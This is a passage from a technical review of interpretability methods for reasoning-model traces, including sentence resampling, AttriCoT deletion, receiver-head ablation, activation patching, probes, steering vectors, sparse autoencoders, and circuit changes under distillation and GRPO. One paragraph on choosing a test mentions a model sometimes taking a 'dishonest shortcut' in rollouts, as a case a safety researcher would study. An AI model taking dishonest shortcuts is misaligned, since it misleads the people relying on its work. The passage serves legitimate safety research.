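Bogdan and colleagues used the same tables to test receiver heads. They compared each sentence's receiver-head score with the average size of its effects on distant later sentences. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for effects measured by resampling and 0.19 for effects measured by attention suppression.

A correlation of 0.22 is useful for narrowing a search but poor for judging a single sentence. In a trace of 144 sentences, the top fifth by attention contains 29. If both scores are roughly normally distributed, about nine of those 29 would also be in the top fifth by influence, compared with about six if the scores were unrelated. The other 20 of the most influential sentences would be outside the top fifth by attention.

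Noise in resampling lowers the observed correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. A sentence's position could raise or lower the correlation, because both attention and the measured effects may vary with how much text follows the sentence. These figures concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer.

A sentence can receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the answer. Self-checking sentences, for example, get some of the highest receiver-head scores, but their counterfactual importance is fairly low. This is probably in part because a check often confirms a result the model would have kept anyway. Later sentences may refer back to the check even if it changed nothing.

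### Deleting sentences from a fixed trace

A newer method, AttriCoT, tests sentences by deleting them. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the question, trace and answer into units such as sentences. They remove one unit at a time, run the shortened text through the model, and record the probability of every later unit. The method then fits a linear model:

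$$S_t=\gamma_t+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau t}\,I_\tau$$

S_t is the average log-probability per token of unit t. I_τ is 1 if the earlier unit τ is present and 0 if it is missing, and β_τt is the importance of unit τ to unit t. Units of the question have similar terms. If units are removed one at a time and the optional penalty on large coefficients is left out, β_τt equals the fall in S_t when unit τ is removed. For example, if the average log-probability of a sentence is −0.4 with the full text and −0.9 without unit τ, the importance is 0.5. On average, the model gives each token of that sentence about 61 per cent of its former probability.

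The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. A trace of 144 sentences needs roughly 150 runs over about 4,200 tokens each, or 0.6 million tokens in total, with no new text to generate. This takes far less computation than generating 30 million tokens one at a time. Attention suppression needs about as many runs as AttriCoT.

Wei and colleagues compared the methods on four reasoning models. For each method, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with those the method ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of a later unit fell. A higher score means a larger fall. The table gives the GSM8K scores for the standard version of AttriCoT and the best version of every other method. The best version of attention suppression was the one without the logarithm.

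| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-8B distilled from R1 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Attention suppression | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model to rank the units | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Blocking attention in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

AttriCoT's lead over attention suppression comes partly from how the two were compared. The test deletes units and measures the fall in log-probability, which is also how AttriCoT calculates its scores. Attention suppression leaves the text in place and measures changes in the whole distribution of predictions, so it ranks units by a different measure from the one tested. Attention suppression still scored nearly as well, and slightly higher for Qwen3-8B on a set of logic puzzles.

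The last row tests a computational shortcut, not raw attention weights or receiver heads. Wei and colleagues blocked attention to a unit in a single layer, then skipped most of the remaining network to save computation. The low score shows that this shortcut loses much of a sentence's effect, which fits the idea that influence passes through many layers.

Like attention suppression, AttriCoT has difficulty with repetition. If two sentences state the same result, deleting either one may change little, even though deleting both would change the outcome. Wei and colleagues doubled the number of runs by also deleting random pairs of sentences, which raised the scores in the table by less than 1 per cent. Their linear model adds the effects of separate sentences, so it cannot represent a sentence that matters only when another is deleted.

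Deleting a plan tests whether the rest of the trace is still probable to the model without it. Once the trace contains the calculations that follow from the plan, the model can often infer what it was doing, so the deletion may have little effect. Resampling tests whether the model would have done those calculations at all.

### Switching off receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested the receiver heads by switching them off. They chose 32 MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 10 and 90 per cent of the time and ran the model 16 times on each. They then switched off the strongest receiver heads, ranked by kurtosis, and compared this with switching off the same number of other heads in each layer. This control matters because receiver heads are more common in late layers, where losing heads might do unusual damage whatever their attention patterns.

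| Heads switched off, out of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 128 heads switched off, accuracy in neither condition differed significantly from normal. With 256, the gap between the conditions was about four points, well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The conditions differed clearly only at 512 heads (p = 0.02). This difference remained when Bogdan and colleagues excluded responses that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without an answer.

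The results suggest that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads. But removing 512 control heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, about three quarters of the 36.4-point drop from removing receiver heads. Most of that drop therefore came from removing so many heads, rather than from removing receiver heads in particular.

The test also became less specific as it included more heads. The top 512 are more than a quarter of the model's heads, and many of them have much less sharply peaked attention than the 16 or 32 used to analyse traces. In some late layers, most heads were in the top 512, so the control group had to include some of the same heads. This overlap could have made the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was.

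Such weak localisation has several possible explanations. Many heads may share in retrieving earlier steps, so that others compensate when some are switched off. Long traces also give the model many chances to correct an error, as Bogdan and colleagues point out. Or receiver heads may have little to do with the steps that determine the answer. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because a head can help with a problem in many ways. A more specific test would switch off a small group of receiver heads and check whether the model stopped following its own plans while its arithmetic stayed as accurate as before.

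### Patching an answer from one trace into another

Activation patching changes an internal state without removing anything. In their study of the R1 distilled models, Zhang and colleagues of Microsoft used pairs of questions with the same two options but different correct answers. In one pair, the first question is whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and the second is the same question about a hexagon. For each pair, they copied part of the residual stream from the first run into the second and checked whether the model's preference moved towards the first question's answer, in this case from 6 towards 5.

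They measured the change with the logit difference, the model's raw score for one answer minus its score for the other:

$$\text{normalised effect}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{second}}}{LD_{\text{first}}-LD_{\text{second}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the second run's logit difference, and an effect of 1 means the second run now favours the first run's answer as strongly as the first run did. If the logit difference is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second before patching, an effect of 0.5 brings the second run's difference to 0, where the two answers are equally likely.

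In the example that Zhang and colleagues show in detail, patching the answer near the end of the reasoning trace had an effect of up to about 0.5. They describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but if the logit differences were evenly balanced, it would only bring the model to a tie. The result still shows that the final answer depends partly on the internal state at that point in the trace.

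Patching the trace had less effect in later layers, starting at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the final answer began to have an effect. This suggests that information moves from the trace to the answer in the middle layers, where Zhang and colleagues found most reasoning-focus heads. But they patched the whole residual stream, so the experiment does not show that those heads moved the information.

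The task was artificial, which makes the result hard to apply to ordinary reasoning. OpenAI's o1 generated 200 pairs of questions, and 22 to 67 remained for each model after checks on wording and length. Zhang and colleagues padded the two texts to equal length, gave both a standard ending that stated the answer just before the trace closed, and then patched that stated answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can copy a conclusion from its trace, but not that an earlier plan or calculation influenced the conclusion. The effect was larger when the trace and the final answer introduced the answer with the same formatting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be involved, and simple copying would also explain the difference.

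### Moving a computation into another prompt

Even when patching changes an answer, it may not be clear what the copied state contained. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence about an attention head. Removing the head may damage performance. A simple classifier may identify the task from the head's activity. Restoring that activity in the same prompt may repair the damage. Copying it into a different prompt may make the model perform the original computation there.

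In one example, switching off five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmed its answers to questions about adding and subtracting times much more than its answers to other kinds of question. The most important of the five carried readable information about the task, and restoring its activity over the prompt reversed 82 per cent of the damage caused by switching it off. This evidence might suggest that the head signals whether to add or subtract.

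Quirke then copied the head's state from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which more than tripled its probability. But a control patch from a question that asked for the same computation as the target raised that log-probability by 1.338, so the patch had moved something general about the prompt, not an instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested this way passed cleanly.

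The general method may miss some real computations, so the failures do not prove that no head carries one. The method worked with a state already known to encode a task when the prompt left the task unspecified, raising the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent. The same state had no effect when the prompt specified a different task. Quirke also tested only short questions, in three models without specialised reasoning training.

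Bogdan and colleagues' ablation provides weak evidence that removing receiver heads does damage. Zhang and colleagues' patching moved a state between prompts, but not the state of any particular head. A control in Quirke's style could make that experiment more informative by copying in the number 5 from a trace about an unrelated question with the same answer. If this changed the hexagon answer just as much, the original patch would have carried the digit 5 and nothing specific to the reasoning about pentagons.

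### Choosing a test for a particular sentence

The right test depends on what a researcher wants to know. In the earlier example of a sentence rejecting a dishonest shortcut, a safety researcher may want to know whether writing the sentence kept the model from taking the shortcut. Resampling tests this directly. If the model took the shortcut in 3 of 100 rollouts with the sentence and in 30 of 100 where it wrote something different, the sentence probably made a difference. If the rates were equal, the choice may have been determined earlier in the reasoning, or the sentence may have had no bearing on it.

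Attention suppression and AttriCoT are better for testing whether a particular later passage draws on the sentence. If the trace repeats the rejection elsewhere, the researcher should block or delete all the repetitions together.

Attention weights cannot answer either question, but they can help the researcher decide which sentences to test, and a single pass over the trace gives the weights for every sentence. Contribution weights take a little more computation and would remove some of the misleading cases. Using them instead of raw attention in the receiver-head method would show whether its rankings depend on tokens that add little to a head's output. Because many influential sentences receive little attention, the researcher should also test some low-ranked sentences, especially those where the model chooses between approaches.

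## Signals in the model's internal activations

Researchers study a model's activations to find out what information a head carries, because neither attention weights nor contribution weights show this. These activations are the vectors in the residual stream and the outputs of heads and layers.

### Probes for the correctness of an answer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's recorded activations, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind multiplies an activation vector h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

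$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Bogdan and colleagues' classifier for sentence types was a probe, but a reader can usually tell a sentence's type from the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tried to predict something the text does not reveal, namely whether an intermediate answer is correct. (This is a third Zhang group, at New York University.)

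One study trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether an answer reached during reasoning was right. It split traces from five R1 distilled models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged the pieces so that each contained an answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash marked each answer right or wrong. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the final token of each piece. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe had an AUC of 0.84, meaning it scored a right answer above a wrong one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough used up to 24 per cent fewer tokens without lowering accuracy.

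How well a probe works depends on the subject. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on a set of logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on such puzzles scored only 0.67 on that set.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from before the answer appeared. Its accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a piece, 69 per cent halfway through and 79 per cent at its peak. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were right. If 70 per cent were, always guessing "right" would score 70 per cent. An early signal might also reflect how hard the problem is rather than how well the attempt is going. Testing the probe on right and wrong attempts at the same problem would distinguish these explanations.

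Other probes are meant to identify the final answer. According to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes on single tokens performed near chance on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Probes with their own attention step, which combines activations from many tokens, succeeded in the second half of R1's layers. Such a probe can use information spread across tokens, but it may combine that information in a way the model never does.

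### Why a model may not use a readable signal

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives three reasons for caution about accurate probes. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, a flexible enough probe can fit noise, and later layers may not use the property. For example, suppose one entry of an activation vector is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and every later layer multiplies that entry by zero. A probe on that entry would be perfectly accurate, but changing the entry would not affect the output.

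In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in a 3-million-parameter model they trained to solve a number puzzle by trying operations and backtracking. Near the end of a trace, probes predicted eventual success with an AUC of about 0.94. They then added vectors to the activations to steer the model towards success. They derived these vectors in three ways, one of which directly optimised for correct answers, but none consistently improved the model's reasoning. The model may still use the signal, because adding a fixed vector is a crude intervention. Larger models may also behave differently.

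A probe for the final answer can also pick up the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*) used puzzles with several named candidates. They took activations from Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, when the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer.

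| Target | Probe accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Next candidate named | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

A probe for the final answer worked well only just before that answer appeared in the conclusion. Its accuracy was 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer and 86 per cent one token before.

The next candidate was easier to predict than the final answer when the model wrote its working as ordinary output, with its reasoning mode off. Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, using MMLU questions and a probe that covered the whole trace. The two tests also used different models, tasks and probes, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

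The better evidence comes from studies that both read a signal and change it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) derived a yes-or-no direction from activations at the last token before any reasoning. According to Han and colleagues' summary, the study decoded answers the model had committed to in advance and steered them by altering the activations.

### Steering vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

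*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, by Venhoff and colleagues, applied steering, which Chen and colleagues combined with self-reading scores, to particular reasoning behaviors. They generated traces for 500 tasks, from spatial puzzles to probability, and had GPT-4o label the passages in which the model backtracked or expressed uncertainty, among other behaviors. For each behavior and layer they calculated

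$$u=\bar a_{\text{behavior}}-\bar a_{\text{all}}$$

where the first term is the average activation in the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, and the second is the average over the full dataset. The subtraction removes whatever the passages share with the rest of the trace. If the averages were (3, 5) and (1, 5), the vector would be (2, 0). The researchers then rescaled each vector to the length of a typical activation.

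To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token predictions. Running the model again for every vector and layer would be slow, so they used the gradient, which gives the approximate effect of a small change in the activations. The estimates peaked in the middle layers. For both backtracking and uncertainty, they chose layer 12 in the 8B Llama and layer 29 in the 14B Qwen. They avoided the Llama's earliest layers, where the vectors closely resembled the vectors for individual words.

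On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the model switch approaches more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The uncertainty vector worked the same way. The two vectors partly overlap, which makes sense if models often express doubt before switching.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o's labels both defined the behaviors and measured the results. A vector that only made the model write "wait" more often could pass this test even if the model didn't really change its approach. The evaluation also counted behaviors rather than correct answers, and it capped each response at 1,000 tokens, much shorter than many traces.

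*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the text of a steered response matters. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B had to answer GSM8K problems directly, steering an internal feature raised its accuracy from 36.8 to 74.8 per cent. But the average response also grew from 66 tokens to 651, nearly as long as ordinary responses with written reasoning, which were 77.4 per cent accurate. The steering probably helped by making the model write out its working.

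### ThinkEdit and short reasoning

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) traced very short reasoning to individual attention heads. They noticed that R1 distilled models sometimes write very short traces and then make mistakes, even though short traces should occur on easy problems. From responses to 1,000 GSM8K problems, they took traces longer than 1,000 tokens and traces shorter than 100. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations at each layer as that layer's direction for reasoning length.

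Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models tested. On GSM8K, steering towards longer reasoning raised the 8B Llama's accuracy by about 10 per cent and lowered the 1.5B Qwen's by about the same amount.

Sun and colleagues then measured how far each head's average output in the short traces pointed in the short direction. They selected the top 2 per cent of heads, mostly in the middle layers, and edited the weights that determine what these heads write to the residual stream:

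$$W_o\leftarrow W_o\,(I-\hat v\hat v^{T})$$

Here v̂ is the short direction, scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The edit removes the part of the head's output that lies along v̂. If v̂ is (1, 0) and a head would have output (3, 4), it now outputs (0, 4). The edit changed about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

| Distilled model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
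|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 90.8% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama-8B | 82.3% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 79.2% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 82.7% |

The gains on GSM8K are clear, but those on MATH-500 are smaller than the reported variation across ten runs. The edit mainly lengthened the shortest responses. On GSM8K, the shortest 5 per cent of the 14B model's traces grew from 77 to 95 tokens on average, while its traces overall became 3.5 per cent longer. Some improvements may have little to do with reasoning. The 1.5B model's accuracy on elementary mathematics questions from MMLU rose from 68.5 to 86.2 per cent, but Sun and colleagues found that the unedited model had sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format.

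It is less certain that the selected heads cause short reasoning specifically. The ranking used only short traces, so a head that writes the same vector in every trace, long or short, could rank highly. The averages for long traces also include many tokens from late positions, so the direction may partly encode position in the text. Editing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers would show how much the choice of heads matters.

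### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require researchers to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. It is a separate network with two steps:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

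The input x is the model's activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f show how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

where d_i is the direction of feature i. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token.

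Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using half chat data and half R1 reasoning traces. Each activation had 4,096 numbers, and the SAE had 65,536 features. On average, about 85 features were active at once, and together they accounted for 84.2 per cent of the variance in the activations.

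To find features related to reasoning, the researchers chose ten words that are much more common in R1's traces than in ordinary written solutions and that suggest hesitation or a change of direction. They scored each feature by

$$p_i^{\text{near}}\,H_i^{0.7}-p_i^{\text{elsewhere}}$$

Each p_i is the feature's share of all feature activity, either within a few tokens of these words or in the rest of the text. H_i is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

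Amplifying the most successful feature raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, a gain of four problems out of 30, when the majority answer from four attempts was used. The best result on MATH-500 was a rise from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent. But Galichin and colleagues had first tried all 46 features on MATH-500. Only nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, while eight lowered it by more than two points. They reported results mainly for the nine best, so some of the gain on MATH-500 is likely due to chance in selecting the features.

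They also conclude that the features exist only in reasoning models. An SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text contained none of the 46 features. Further training on the base model's activations for reasoning traces recovered 4 per cent of them, and subsequent training on the reasoning model with the same traces brought the total to 60 per cent. However, an SAE adapted to the reasoning model with ordinary text also contained none, although the features came from that model. Their absence from an SAE therefore doesn't show that the model lacks them.

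### Reasoning features or cue words

Because the search starts from words, the features it finds may respond to wording rather than reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the sparsity penalty encourages this. For example, reasoning might add 1 to a direction for a cue such as "wait", and 0.1 to each of 100 other directions that vary with the problem. The two parts have the same length. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every entry and sets entries smaller than 0.2 to zero, the cue's entry falls to 0.8 and the other 100 become zero.

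Ma and colleagues tested SAEs, including Galichin and colleagues' SAE, in 22 combinations of model, layer and text. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted into the web text a few of the tokens that activate each feature most strongly. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became measurably more active. For the R1 distilled model, the figure was 77 per cent for features chosen from mathematics traces and 59 per cent for those chosen from traces on general questions.

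Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the remaining features with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote ordinary text meant to activate each feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. The model found counterexamples for every feature. The standard was strict, since a feature that usually activates on reasoning but has a few exceptions would also fail. Ma and colleagues also chose their features differently from Galichin and colleagues, so they may not have tested all 46 of the earlier group's features. Their results do not rule out a representation of reasoning that is spread over many features.

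Experiments that switch features off also show reasoning mixed with style. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the most active features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which consistently disrupted mathematical formatting and boxed answers. With reasoning on, the model wrote longer continuations that contained more remarks about its own thinking but less information.

SAEs can also help check a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truthfulness probe into SAE features and tested which ones affected the model's behavior. Features selected partly for their level of activity changed the behavior in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as the features closest to the probe's direction.

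### Explaining an attention score

SAE features can also help explain why a head attends to a particular token. Before the softmax, and leaving out the scaling, a head's score for a pair of tokens is x_qᵀWx_k. Here x_q and x_k are the activations of the attending and attended tokens, and W combines the head's query and key parameters. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced each activation with its SAE features, which splits the score into a sum over pairs of features:

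$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,(d_i^{T}Wd_j)+\text{remainder}$$

The numbers a_i and b_j are the feature activations at the two tokens. If a feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" has an activation of 2, a feature for "correct answer" has an activation of 3, and their interaction through W is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the SAE did not reconstruct.

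The Anthropic team applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. For a question about whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" because the two matched. Another group did so when the colour was wrong, such as "red". Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 without first computing the total. Similar heads could be involved when a reasoning model checks its work, but the examples were short prompts without long reasoning traces.

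The method explains a token's attention score but not its final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues had to look for the important competing tokens by hand. Many current models also adjust queries and keys according to position, and this adjustment can affect the score without appearing in any feature.

### HeadVis

A head's behavior on one task may be a small part of what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining heads across a broad sample of text. A user can sort heads by various measures, see where each one attends in many examples, and break individual scores into features.

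One head that the team had previously studied for tracking line width also connects the parts of words that the tokenizer splits, and the two parts of years such as 1776. This explanation was still incomplete, because the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, and the team had not predicted this limit from the feature analysis. Receiver heads and reasoning-focus heads are also named for their behavior on one kind of text, so they may have other functions in other kinds.

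An attended token can be misleading because an earlier head may have copied information to it from elsewhere in the text. Another example is a passage about a trip to Zambia, in which a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to connect places that do not belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Similarly, a head in a reasoning trace could attend to a full stop or a "so" that holds a result from somewhere else.

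The tool is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Luger and colleagues only partly understood some heads. They describe heads that often attend over long distances as less studied, but these heads matter most in a long trace.

### Tools for open-weight reasoning models

Researchers who want to do the same with an open-weight reasoning model can already get many of the components they need. Galichin and colleagues' SAE covers R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs on the full DeepSeek-R1, one general and one for mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features for behaviors such as backtracking. The company also released databases of the text that activates each feature most, for researchers who cannot run such a large model.

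The HeadVis interface is open source, with instructions for connecting it to other models. Users have to supply the software that computes attention patterns and feature explanations, and the release leaves out some functions, including typing in new text. The public demonstrations cover Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model that does not write long reasoning traces, and some heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

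Explaining attention throughout a reasoning model would require an SAE for the residual stream at every layer, since heads in different layers read different activations. It would also take a great deal of computation. With 85 active features at each token, one attention score splits into 7,225 feature pairs. For each head, a 4,208-token trace has about 8.9 million scores, or roughly 64 billion pairs. Researchers would therefore need a less computationally intensive method, such as receiver-head scores or attention suppression, to choose which connections to explain.

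## What distillation and reinforcement learning change inside a model

Another way to narrow the search is to compare a reasoning model with the model it started from and examine only what training changed. Distillation and reinforcement learning might change different things, because only distillation trains a model on another model's text. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for such differences among attention heads and concluded that both kinds of training bring new heads into use.

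### Scoring the connections between heads

Park and colleagues treat a model as a network whose nodes are its attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge connects one node to a later one and represents the part of the earlier node's output that the later node takes as input. A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for most of a particular behavior.

To find the important edges, they ran each model on two versions of a text, called clean and corrupted. Activation patching could test an edge by sending the clean output along it during the corrupted run, but every edge would need its own run. Park and colleagues used a cheaper approximation based on gradients:

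$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u-z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x_v}$$

Here z_u and z'_u are the outputs of node u in the clean and corrupted runs, and x_v is the input of node v. L is the KL divergence between the model's current prediction and its prediction in the clean run. The gradient measures how a small change in v's input would affect L. Because the gradient at a single point can be misleading, the method blends the corrupted text into the clean one in m steps and averages the gradients.

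For example, if u's output is (2, 1) in the clean run and (1, 1) in the corrupted run, the difference is (1, 0). With an average gradient of (−0.3, 0.5), the score is −0.3, so restoring the clean output would bring the prediction closer to the clean one. The second entry adds nothing to the score because it is the same in both runs. The ranking uses the score's absolute value, 0.3.

Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then simplified the circuit with a further cut-off. They count a head as newly active if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's. Every head produces an output for every token, so these heads were already producing outputs in the starting model. A head may have entered the circuit because its edges rose from just below the cut-off to just above it, or because edges that used to outrank them became weaker.

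### New heads under each kind of training

For their main comparison, Park and colleagues started with a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its circuit for AIME 2024 problems contained 56 of its 336 heads. They compared it with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and with versions they trained themselves, either by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces or by GRPO.

| Training | Newly active heads |
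|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation | 32 |
| Supervised training on OpenR1-Math traces | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math problems | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K problems | 20 |

About two thirds of the starting model's heads stayed in the circuit after distillation, so distillation mostly extended the old circuit. During supervised training, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most remained until the end. Under GRPO, heads joined and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The 19 heads in the table probably accumulated over many checkpoints, since Park and colleagues mention a single new head at step 2,500. They describe GRPO as a search that tries out heads and discards those that do not help.

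The new heads were mostly in early and middle layers after DeepSeek's distillation, but mostly in middle and late layers after supervised training. This difference is harder to explain, because both methods fine-tune a model on written reasoning.

The contrast was less clear in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Supervised training again added many lasting heads, but GRPO also added many after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama was weaker at mathematics and had more to learn. The small number of new heads under GRPO may therefore be specific to Qwen. Qwen's supervised run also used a learning rate 40 times that of its main GRPO run, which could have made the supervised changes larger. But the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama gained many heads under GRPO at an even lower rate.

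Park and colleagues list the starting model as the version of Qwen2.5-Math that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions, but DeepSeek distilled R1 into the version without that training. Some of the 32 heads may therefore reflect Alibaba's fine-tuning. Some of the turnover under GRPO could also be noise from heads near the cut-off. Building several circuits for one checkpoint from different samples of text would show how much the list of heads varies when the model stays the same.

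### Thinking on and off

Some models let the user turn the reasoning trace off. For Qwen3-8B, this adds an empty pair of thinking markers to the prompt, and the model goes straight to its answer. Park and colleagues built circuits for both modes and found no attention heads that were active only with thinking on. The circuit with thinking off largely overlapped with the circuit with thinking on but contained many more heads. They interpret the extra heads as compensation for the missing trace.

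When the model answered without a reasoning trace, switching off a few of these extra heads raised its accuracy from 30.0 to 36.6 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 13.3 to 20.0 per cent on AIME 2025, a gain of two problems out of 30 on each. Accuracy on AMC, an easier mathematics competition, fell from 67.4 to 61.4 per cent. Halving the heads' output, rather than switching them off, lowered the AIME 2024 score to 20.0 per cent. When the model had up to 64 attempts at each problem, the intact version scored slightly higher. This fits the suggestion that the extra heads support a wider range of approaches, but the mixed results leave their role unclear.

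Both modes use the same parameters, so any difference between their circuits must come from the prompt and the text that follows it. Park and colleagues saw a similar effect in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose circuit became more complex when they left out the thinking marker. A head can therefore become "newly active" without any training.

### Switching the new heads off

To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of five to ten of them to zero. For comparison, they did the same to heads found only in the starting model's circuit and to heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. GPQA, the third test in the table, consists of graduate-level science questions.

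| Distilled model and heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, none | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen-1.5B, new heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen-1.5B, starting model's heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-1.5B, trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-7B, none | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Qwen-7B, new heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
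| Qwen-7B, starting model's heads | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen-7B, trivia heads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 79.5% |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the smaller model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent on AIME 2024 is a loss of one problem. On AIME 2025 it lost three. In the 7B model, the same ablation raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent, a gain of four problems. Every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems, which is consistent with one attempt per problem. In that case, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 30 per cent could easily move by two problems through chance.

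The 7B model's score without ablation also looks low. DeepSeek reported an average of 55.5 per cent for this model on AIME 2024, much closer to the 53.3 per cent it scored after ablation. The apparent improvement may only reflect an unlucky run by the intact model.

Removing the trivia heads reduced the small model's mathematics scores to zero, a drop too large to be chance. This is probably because the group included a head that the model needs to write coherent text at all, not because mathematics depends on trivia. Removing trivia heads from the 7B model did no comparable damage. A large fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a head specialises in reasoning.

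The starting model's heads make a better comparison. Removing them lowered the 1.5B model's scores on AMC and GPQA more than removing the new heads did. On the two AIME sets, removing the new heads lowered scores more, but the difference was only three problems in total.

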